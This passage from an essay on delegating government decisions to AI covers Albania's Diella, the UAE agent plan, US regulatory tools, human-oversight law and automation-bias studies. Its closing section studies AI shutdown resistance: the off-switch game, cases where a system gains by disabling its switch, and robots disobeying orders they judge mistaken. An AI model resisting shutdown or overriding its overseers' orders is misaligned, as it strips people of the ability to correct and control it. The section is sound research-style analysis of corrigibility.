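There is no public evidence that Diella has taken over decisions on tenders, and statements by several officials suggest it has not. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that those in charge had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that nothing public shows the system now makes decisions on its own.

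The official target dates are hard to reconcile. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, the government's press office, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by "autumn of next year". On 7 October 2026 she was still promising a start, which would come "within autumn" according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. If the notice dates from 2025, both statements point to autumn 2026. If it dates from 2026, they are a year apart, perhaps because she meant a first trial in one and the full system in the other.

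Rama made more promises in November, when he presented a new model of central purchasing, in which one specialised body buys on behalf of many ministries. Technology would support every step, but decision-making would "remain human", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would concentrate on particular stages of procurement. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, and that the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Diella is therefore very unlikely to have decided any tender by mid-November 2026, fourteen months after it got the title.

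Manual checking would be valuable if it happens. A losing bidder would be a better auditor than most citizens because she has the motive and the knowledge to find a bad criterion. But she can only check whether the process followed its criteria, and she would need a further right to challenge the criteria themselves.

### Who answers for Diella

The opposition asked Rama's party whom the police should arrest if Diella made a mistake or assisted a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. When 39 opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees that formed the government, the Constitutional Court found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet, so Diella was not legally a minister. The decrees had instead made Rama responsible, on top of his other duties, for setting up and running a "virtual minister".

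The court dismissed the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"*, the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. It said that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace them. An official who holds a power by law is responsible for how she uses it, with or without AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës"* adds that the court wants institutions to be able to suspend such a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

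The court held that it couldn't review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had raised, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. It did not rule that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

People still formally hold all four powers, but the ruling could leave it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If one official approves the terms that Diella drafts, another approves the price ceiling and a third approves the award, a mistake in the first step may surface only in the last. The ruling makes each official answerable for her own step, and each could plausibly say that the fault was not hers. ABC Color notes that the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's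 decisions.

### The agency behind the minister

In December 2025 AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Charter 97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister* calls the director Elira Kana, which looks like an error, since Tirana Times, El País, ABC Color and Albeu all name Karçanaj.

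These remain accusations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a 2026 investigation by OCCRP, an international network of investigative reporters. It reports that prosecutors had charged the two officials, but as of August nobody in the case had been indicted. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. A later report, Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*, describes Karçanaj as the agency's former director and says a court has ordered her to report regularly to prosecutors.

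OCCRP also found that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. The case is still relevant to the promise of incorruptible tenders, because prosecutors say the group used threats and violence to make rival firms drop their appeals. They also suspect that it had one technology entrepreneur kidnapped. If three firms bid €8 million, €9 million and €12 million for a contract and threats drive away the first two, even an incorruptible program will correctly rank the €12 million bid first, because it is the only one left.

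An impartial program could reduce favouritism in the scoring of bids and flag suspicious patterns, such as the same firm winning repeatedly after its rivals withdraw. But someone has to act on the flags, and the agency that maintains the program would be well placed to stop the program from raising them. The opposition politician Jorida Tabaku told El País that, where the surrounding system lacks integrity, AI may centralise power in a black box instead of exposing abuses.

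If every ministry used one system, a criminal group could also corrupt every tender by bribing only the people who run that system. Before Diella, the group would have had to bribe officials in many ministries.

### Half of a government

The United Arab Emirates has announced the largest transfer of government work to AI so far. On 23 April 2026 its cabinet said that AI agents working with limited supervision would deliver half of government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, as writing that AI "is no longer a tool" because it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and the minister of cabinet affairs leads the task force carrying it out.

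In November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, where ministries can build and run agents without each buying its own equipment. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first partners. An "Agent Control Tower" is to supervise the agents, with AI systems and human reviewers auditing it continuously. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees to work with agents. From March 2027 it will introduce Mira, an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language and finds the right department.

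What "half" means depends on who describes the plan. The National counts services. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* refers to "sectors, services and operations", and Faisal to sectors, services and processes. The difference could be enormous. Take an imaginary ministry with four services:

| Service | Cases a year |
|---|---|
| Licence renewals | 900,000 |
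| Changes of address | 80,000 |
| Business permits | 15,000 |
| Appeals over residence permits | 5,000 |

If agents took over permits and appeals, the ministry could report that it had moved half of its services to them, although these make up only 2 percent of its cases. Renewals alone make up 90 percent of cases but only a quarter of services. Handing over permits and appeals would also be much more serious, because a wrong decision on a residence appeal can force someone to leave the country.

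Even a clear count of services would not show how much the agents decide. An agent might read an application and fill in a form for an official, or it might refuse the application and send the refusal letter itself. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company in the UAE, told Computer Weekly that 50 percent is achievable if it means services in which AI assists, particularly simple ones with many users. He thought questions of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. On that reading, the government could meet its target without handing over much authority.

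Some of the other targets are just as vague. Faisal reports a goal of improving the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 percent. If officials now get 80 percent of cases right, a 90 percent increase would take them to an impossible 152 percent. The goal could instead mean 90 percent fewer errors, which would bring accuracy to 98 percent. To check that, auditors would need to know the error rate before the government started using the agents.

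How the government plans to judge its own departments may matter more than the headline number. Sheikh Mohammed said it would measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI in redesigning government work. These criteria measure how ministries use AI, but not directly whether residents get the right answers. Holmström and Milgrom described this problem with rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. A minister who must show rapid adoption has a reason to hand over a task even when her staff do it better. The National reports that the rollout will be phased and will depend on continuous assessments of performance and impact. These assessments could correct for this incentive if an unfavourable one can halt a project.

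There is little record of what the agents have done so far. Faisal reports that the government launched the first four in May 2026, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. A tax agent that selects people for audit would have much more authority than a technical support agent that resets passwords, but Faisal doesn't make clear whether the tax agent selects anyone or only helps the auditors.

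Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, recommends that governments sort decisions in advance into those a system may take alone, those that need human review and those that people must lead. Such a list, if published, would be far more informative than the 50 percent target. It would also let residents make specific complaints, which matters in a country whose ministers don't owe their positions to an election.

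### Writing and repealing rules in the United States

American officials have used AI to review federal regulations. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team President Trump had set up. According to slides the newspaper obtained, the tool would go through about 200,000 federal rules, pick out those that no statute requires, and mark roughly half of the total for repeal by January 2026. The housing department, according to the slides, had already used it to decide on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. A White House spokesman replied that nobody had approved a single plan. By the end of January 2026, the government had repealed far fewer rules than the slides proposed.

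The tool's test shows how an objective can leave something out, in this case whether a rule is worth keeping. Suppose a statute allows an agency to limit aircraft noise near schools but doesn't require it to. The limit might be cheap, popular and good for children, but the tool would still mark it for repeal because it checks only whether the law requires the rule. People chose that test, and the selection of rules then followed almost mechanically. A reviewer who checked only whether the tool had read each statute correctly wouldn't consider a rule's merits either.

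In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini, a large language model, draft new regulations. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that rules didn't need to be perfect, only good enough, and that he wanted drafts in weeks. ProPublica also reported that the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

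Formally, a drafting program has only an advisory role. An agency must still publish most proposed rules, consider public comments and defend the result in court, and it is responsible for the text no matter who or what wrote it. But regulations are full of small choices that nobody debates unless they appear in a draft. If a draft requires inspections every 24 months, staff may discuss whether 18 would be safer. They are less likely to notice that it doesn't mention inspections after a repair. A human drafter who knows the industry might well have included them, and a faster schedule makes it less likely that someone else will add them.

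### Announced and exercised authority

| Case | What officials announced | What the system is known to have done | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A more efficient check on overpayments | Calculated debts for hundreds of thousands of people | Ministers and officials, after court cases and a royal commission |
| Diella | A minister for public tenders, later an aid to officials | Answered questions and issued certificates | The official who holds each legal power, and Rama for running the platform |
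| UAE programme | AI agents in half of government within two years | Four agents since May 2026, with unclear powers | The cabinet |
| US repeal tool | No approved plan, according to the White House | Picked regulations for repeal at the housing department, according to leaked slides | The agency that repeals a rule |
| US transport rules | Faster drafting, in briefings to staff | Helped to draft at least one aviation rule, according to ProPublica | The transport department |

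Publicity is a poor guide to how much authority a system has. Diella has a title, a costume and a case in the Constitutional Court, but the toll algorithm near Seattle makes more decisions about other people's money in a morning than Diella is known to have made in a year. Australia introduced Robodebt as an administrative improvement, and it did more harm than any other system in the table.

One reason is that a leader can announce an AI minister in an afternoon and get attention whether or not the system ever works. Using AI to decide tenders requires specifications, reliable data and a legal basis, and a year later Albania had only just finished writing the specifications. A program that applies an existing rule to existing records needs much less preparation, and officials may not think of it as delegation. The comparison could change quickly if the UAE meets its April 2028 deadline.

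What happens when no official acts shows more reliably than a system's title how much a government has handed over. In Australia the debt notice still went out, whereas in Albania, at least until November 2026, the tender stayed undecided.

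## Does requiring a human decision keep humans in charge?

In Albania, an official still has to act before anything happens to a tender. Several legal systems try to guarantee a human role like this by requiring that a person take certain decisions, or at least be able to overrule the machine. How much control this gives people depends on which decisions the law covers and what the person does before signing.

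### What the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, reads it as a prohibition in principle. There are three exceptions, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*:

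- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards. These may include a right to have a human step in, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

Article 22 wouldn't apply to a toll that every driver pays, because the toll isn't a decision about one person's data. The article probably would apply if a program refused a particular driver a low-income discount.

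Because the rule says "solely", an organisation can get round it by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and called the rest a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection, because only the agency could explain the score and it would have had no duty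 to do so.

Under this ruling, the score's influence on the outcome matters more than who signs the letter. The Court didn't specify how strong that influence must be. A bank that refuses 99 percent of low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60 percent may not.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first draft seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member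 states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks will start once the European Parliament agrees its own. The original article stays in force until the two sides reach a deal. Britain has already replaced it with four new articles, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. Their test is whether a person had any meaningful involvement in the decision.

The EU's AI Act takes another approach. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Designers must let the people overseeing these systems understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article doesn't generally require a person to take each decision, but it is stricter about systems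 that identify people at a distance, for instance by face recognition. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, as InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The reason for the delay, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, is that standards, guidance and national authorities are running late. A toll optimiser would probably fall outside Article 14, because it neither judges individuals nor keeps traffic safe.

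Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. A machine could therefore grant a toll discount to everyone who earns less than $30,000, but it couldn't decide who would suffer "undue hardship". A legislature could let a machine decide by replacing "undue hardship" with the income threshold, but then nobody could help a driver who earns $31,000 and has heavy medical bills.

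In decision 2018-765 DC, of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council allowed authorities to base some individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. They must tell the person affected, explain on request how the algorithm works, and not rely on it alone when ruling on an appeal. Officials must also keep control of the algorithm as it changes, so that they can explain in detail how it treated someone. An algorithm that revises its own rules without an official's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision. If a discount algorithm relearned its settings every night, someone would have to approve each new version.

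American federal law has no general rule requiring a human decision. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that agencies could even use machine learning to make regulations without breaching the Constitution. Congress may delegate power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. An optimiser needs a mathematical objective, which is more precise than most statutes, and officials would still choose it. But if Congress asks only for "just and reasonable" charges, the official who chooses the weights in the objective supplies most of the principle.

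| Rule | What the test depends on | A driver applies for a toll discount |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person takes a real part in the decision | A program may refuse alone only under one of the exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether overseers are able to overrule the system | Staff must be able to reverse a refusal, if the discount counts as an essential benefit |
| Germany, section 35a | Whether the decision involves discretion | A program may apply an income limit but not judge hardship |
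| France, decision 2018-765 DC | Whether officials control and can explain the algorithm | A fixed formula may decide alone, but not one that revises itself |
| United States, as Coglianese and Lehr read the law | Whether people set a clear objective | A program may probably decide, if the driver gets fair notice and a hearing |

The European rules mostly protect individuals from decisions made about them. They barely cover the weight w₃ on poor drivers, although it affects far more people than refusing one person a discount does.

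### Why a signature may decide little

Suppose the council goes further than these laws and requires an officer's approval for every toll. The officer then has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) ask when someone with formal authority also has real authority, effective control over what happens.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Each of them may or may not find out what the projects are worth. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick blindly. Let E be the probability that the superior becomes informed and e the probability that the subordinate does. The superior gains B from her best project. With probability α, the subordinate's favourite is also her best, and otherwise it gives her nothing. Her expected payoff is

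E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of becoming informed.

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. In the second, she knows nothing and the subordinate makes a proposal. Rejecting it would leave her with nothing, so she does better to approve it. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, although the superior signs off on every decision.

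For each unit of extra effort E that she puts into becoming informed, she gains (1 − αe)·B. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or closer to her in aims. If B is 1 and the cost of her effort is E²/2, her best choice is E = 1 − αe. The table applies this formula to the officer and the toll program.

| Toll program | Officer decides | Program decides | Neither is informed |
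|---|---|---|---|
| Informed half the time, α = 0.8 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Always informed, α = 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Always informed, α = 0.95 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

An officer may have good reason to check a good program only rarely. In the middle row, checking every toll would give her a payoff of 0.5, because checking takes so much effort. Never checking would give her 0.8, and checking a fifth of the tolls gives her 0.82. She would know no more about the other four-fifths if a rule forced her to sign them.

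She has more reason to refuse if a bad toll does harm than if it merely gains nothing. With α at 0.8, blind approval stops being worthwhile once the harm from a bad toll is more than four times the gain from a good one. She should then reject any proposal she can't check, which restores her real authority but loses most of the program's help.

The number of decisions makes checking even harder. Spending one minute on each of the 9,600 daily toll decisions in Mukendi's simulated city would take 160 hours, or twenty people working eight-hour shifts, and an officer can't learn much about traffic in a minute.

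A machine is easier to supervise than a person in one respect. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good proposals, so a firm can gain by keeping its managers too busy to interfere. Overruling a toll program doesn't make it search less thoroughly. The council can therefore check it as often as its resources allow, although frequent overruling might still discourage the vendor from improving it.

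### Choosing what the official sees

Whoever selects the options can have real authority over a decision, even when an official studies each option carefully. Suppose the right toll is $5, but the program shows the officer forecasts only for $8, $9 and $11. She compares them and picks $8. Her choice is genuine, and the record would show that she rejected the toll the program recommended, but the toll is still $3 too high.

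With a commercial language model, some of the selection happens before the council buys it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "stacked delegation", meaning that an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits its vendor has already set. The vendor trains the model, the organisation writes its standing instructions, and the employee asks the questions. Park argues that better instructions can move the advice only within the range that the vendor's training allows, which he calls the behavioural feasible set.

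Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the managers can keep producing and monitor the contamination or halt production to find the source. Vendors generally train their models to favour the more cautious or considerate option, in this case halting. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that the company would go bankrupt within months. He counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option in neutral terms chose the other one more than half the time under pressure.

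| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before vendor's later training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The clearest evidence comes from the two versions of Llama, which differ only in the training that turned a raw model into an assistant. The commercial models never reversed on dilemmas about physical safety or honesty. They reversed more often, and at more varied rates, when the welfare of third parties was at stake. GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 percent of those tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11 percent. A council's choice between these models would therefore affect how readily its adviser gives way.

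Park also works out how far a model has to move before it reverses. If it chooses the cautious option with probability p under neutral conditions, the distance to an even split is

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)],

measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. The distance is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a firm default is much harder to shift than a fairly firm one. For the trained Llama, two of the four dilemmas with a distance below 0.3 reversed under at least one kind of pressure, and none of the nine with a distance above 1 did. But nobody outside the vendor can observe how far a model is able to move, so the formula doesn't predict by itself whether a given model will reverse.

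In a second test, the two Llama models ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The untrained model put shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers first 8 percent. The trained model put shareholders first 28 percent of the time and customers first 42 percent. Training changed whose interests came first, much as changing the weights in the toll formula would.

Rigid advice is sometimes appropriate. Many people would want an adviser to keep recommending a halt at the food plant even when the owners are short of money. Park tested advice under simple one-line pressures, with small models and no human decision-makers, so the results don't show that real managers lose control. But they suggest a risk for anyone who reviews a model's advice by asking it again. An official who tells the model that the budget is in crisis and gets the same recommendation may mistake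 the repetition for confirmation.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some ask for "meaningful" human input. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also warned that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system and then blame the official who failed to catch its mistakes.

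Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. People seem to have had trouble telling when the AI was right. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested weaker systems than today's.

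A better system may make review harder because its mistakes are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. Volunteers missed the object 7 percent of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. Similarly, an officer who has approved 500 good tolls in a row may well miss a bad one.

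In recent experiments, professionals let many AI errors through. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. The study was small, and the rate of planted errors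 was much higher than a hospital would tolerate.

This deference may not be specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice, in experiments that included 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The civil-servant experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system, which could have made officials unusually wary of algorithms.

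Judges often overrule algorithms, with mixed results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking but uninformative events.

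A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. A judge deciding on cash bail saw a risk score in a randomly chosen set of cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but that following it automatically would have made them worse. The trial covered one county and a simple scoring tool, so it doesn't contradict the finding that many other judges overrule algorithms badly.

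Both kinds of judge had real authority, including those who used it poorly. A rule that requires a human decision can keep humans in control while making decisions less accurate. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. An officer who rejects a $9 toll because she thinks it is too hard on poor drivers is making a judgement about fairness, not a forecasting error. But her view of fairness then prevails, and the council may have voted for a different one.

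### When review works

Defenders of human review reply that many of these failures come from bad working conditions. Reviewers should do better if they have time, information that doesn't come from the machine, and freedom to disagree without damaging their careers. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, similarly want officials to be able to verify that an AI system's output is correct and appropriate in the setting where they work, with clear lines of human accountability for every decision it affects. In their view, AI should be part of an office's structure, like its hierarchy or its written procedures, and responsibility should stay with people, who respond to reward and punishment.

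Some evidence suggests that requiring a human decision can keep humans in charge. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program gives staff a risk score when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, and the staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

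*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same office, found that staff decisions also reduced a racial disparity. The program alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went on to an investigation. After staff decided, the gap was 9 points. This shows that the staff weren't simply approving scores, though it doesn't establish that every change was right for the child concerned.

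Independent information isn't always enough. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and the patient's medical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not help on average. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI system, not both. For the council, this would mean letting the program price ordinary traffic and leaving prices during wildfires and street festivals to an officer.

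Changing when people see the AI's advice can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice together with an explanation. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. If an office adopted such a design, its staff might press to drop it.

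The council would also have to measure whether its officer's review works, and the share of tolls she rejects won't show this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed tolls are badly wrong. One officer rejects 20 tolls, including 18 of the bad ones, and another rejects 20 but catches only two of the bad ones. Both have rejected 2 percent of the tolls. A better test is to plant errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the council plants 50 bad tolls over a year and the officer catches 30, it can roughly estimate the share of real errors she misses. It would have to keep the planted tolls from reaching the signs, and the planted errors would have to resemble those the program makes.

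Even an officer who caught all 50 would be judging tolls against an objective somebody else had set. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that reviewing outputs keeps people in control when the important choices come earlier. He imagines a city that lets one platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets and then set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrol where they have recorded more incidents, so they record still more there and are sent back. Officials can't find a decision that is clearly wrong, because each one fits the objective.

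The laws described above have the same weakness as Santoro's invented city, because they place the human near the end of the process. He wants governments to set limits earlier, on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and what should trigger a pause. He would enforce these limits by making vendors show how their product meets them before they win a government contract. A reviewer could then check a toll against those limits.

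In a related proposal, Green would require an agency to give evidence, before it uses an algorithm, that the people overseeing it can do the job. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to accept the plan. The council could meet this standard by running the planted-error test during a trial period, while it can still decline to buy the program.

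## Can delegated authority be taken back?

The council may change its mind after it has bought the program and put it in charge of tolls. But the program might keep people from switching it off, or the city might no longer be able to run its roads without it.

The worry is that AI systems that plan ahead, act on their own and can influence whether anyone stops them might resist being shut down. A program that only outputs prices can't do this. A more capable system doesn't need to fear death to keep itself running because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any objective is harder to achieve once the system is off.

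### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system would serve its own objective better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to benefit a human but is unsure what would benefit her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to permit it or switch the robot off.

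Suppose an optimiser has drawn up a new pricing plan. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the plan is worth 10 to the council and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −12. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2. If the optimiser waits, and the council knows whether the plan is good, the council will allow a good plan and switch the optimiser off to stop a bad one. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The optimiser loses nothing by being switched off, because this happens only when the plan would have done harm.

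Real councils make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong choice at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e,

which is more than 1.2 only while e is below 0.44. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs less often when more is at stake, instead of a flat rate.)

The optimiser's reason to wait also shrinks as it becomes surer of the plan.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a council that never errs | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
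|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | No rate; a tie if it never errs |

A system that is certain of the objective therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. People sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a system can be just as certain when its objective is wrong.

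Making the system doubt everything doesn't solve this, because in the model a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If an optimiser could survey residents itself, it might do better to disable the switch, run the survey and then decide.

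### When the system's estimate contradicts its orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives a robot orders instead of pressing a switch. If the robot obeys every order, it can do no better than the human's own judgement. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot can do better by inferring her preferences from her orders and acting on those preferences. As it learns what she prefers, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

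That is an argument for some disobedience, but it depends on the robot having an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys too little if its model omits something the human cares about. For instance, an optimiser's designers might include the council's concerns about speed, air quality and cost but forget noise. The council then orders the optimiser to keep lorries off a quiet road past a hospital at night, which slows traffic, adds fumes and costs everyone more. No weights on the three included aims could justify the order, so the optimiser would treat it as a mistake and disobey.

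Including irrelevant aims in the model makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots richer models than they seem to need, and erring on the side of obedience for now. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Ryan Carey with a related objection to the off-switch result, that a system with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework designed to prevent such resistance.

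Even a correct model and a perfectly rational human don't always ensure that an AI will let itself be switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system, but only the human knows which version her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

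| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| New version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |
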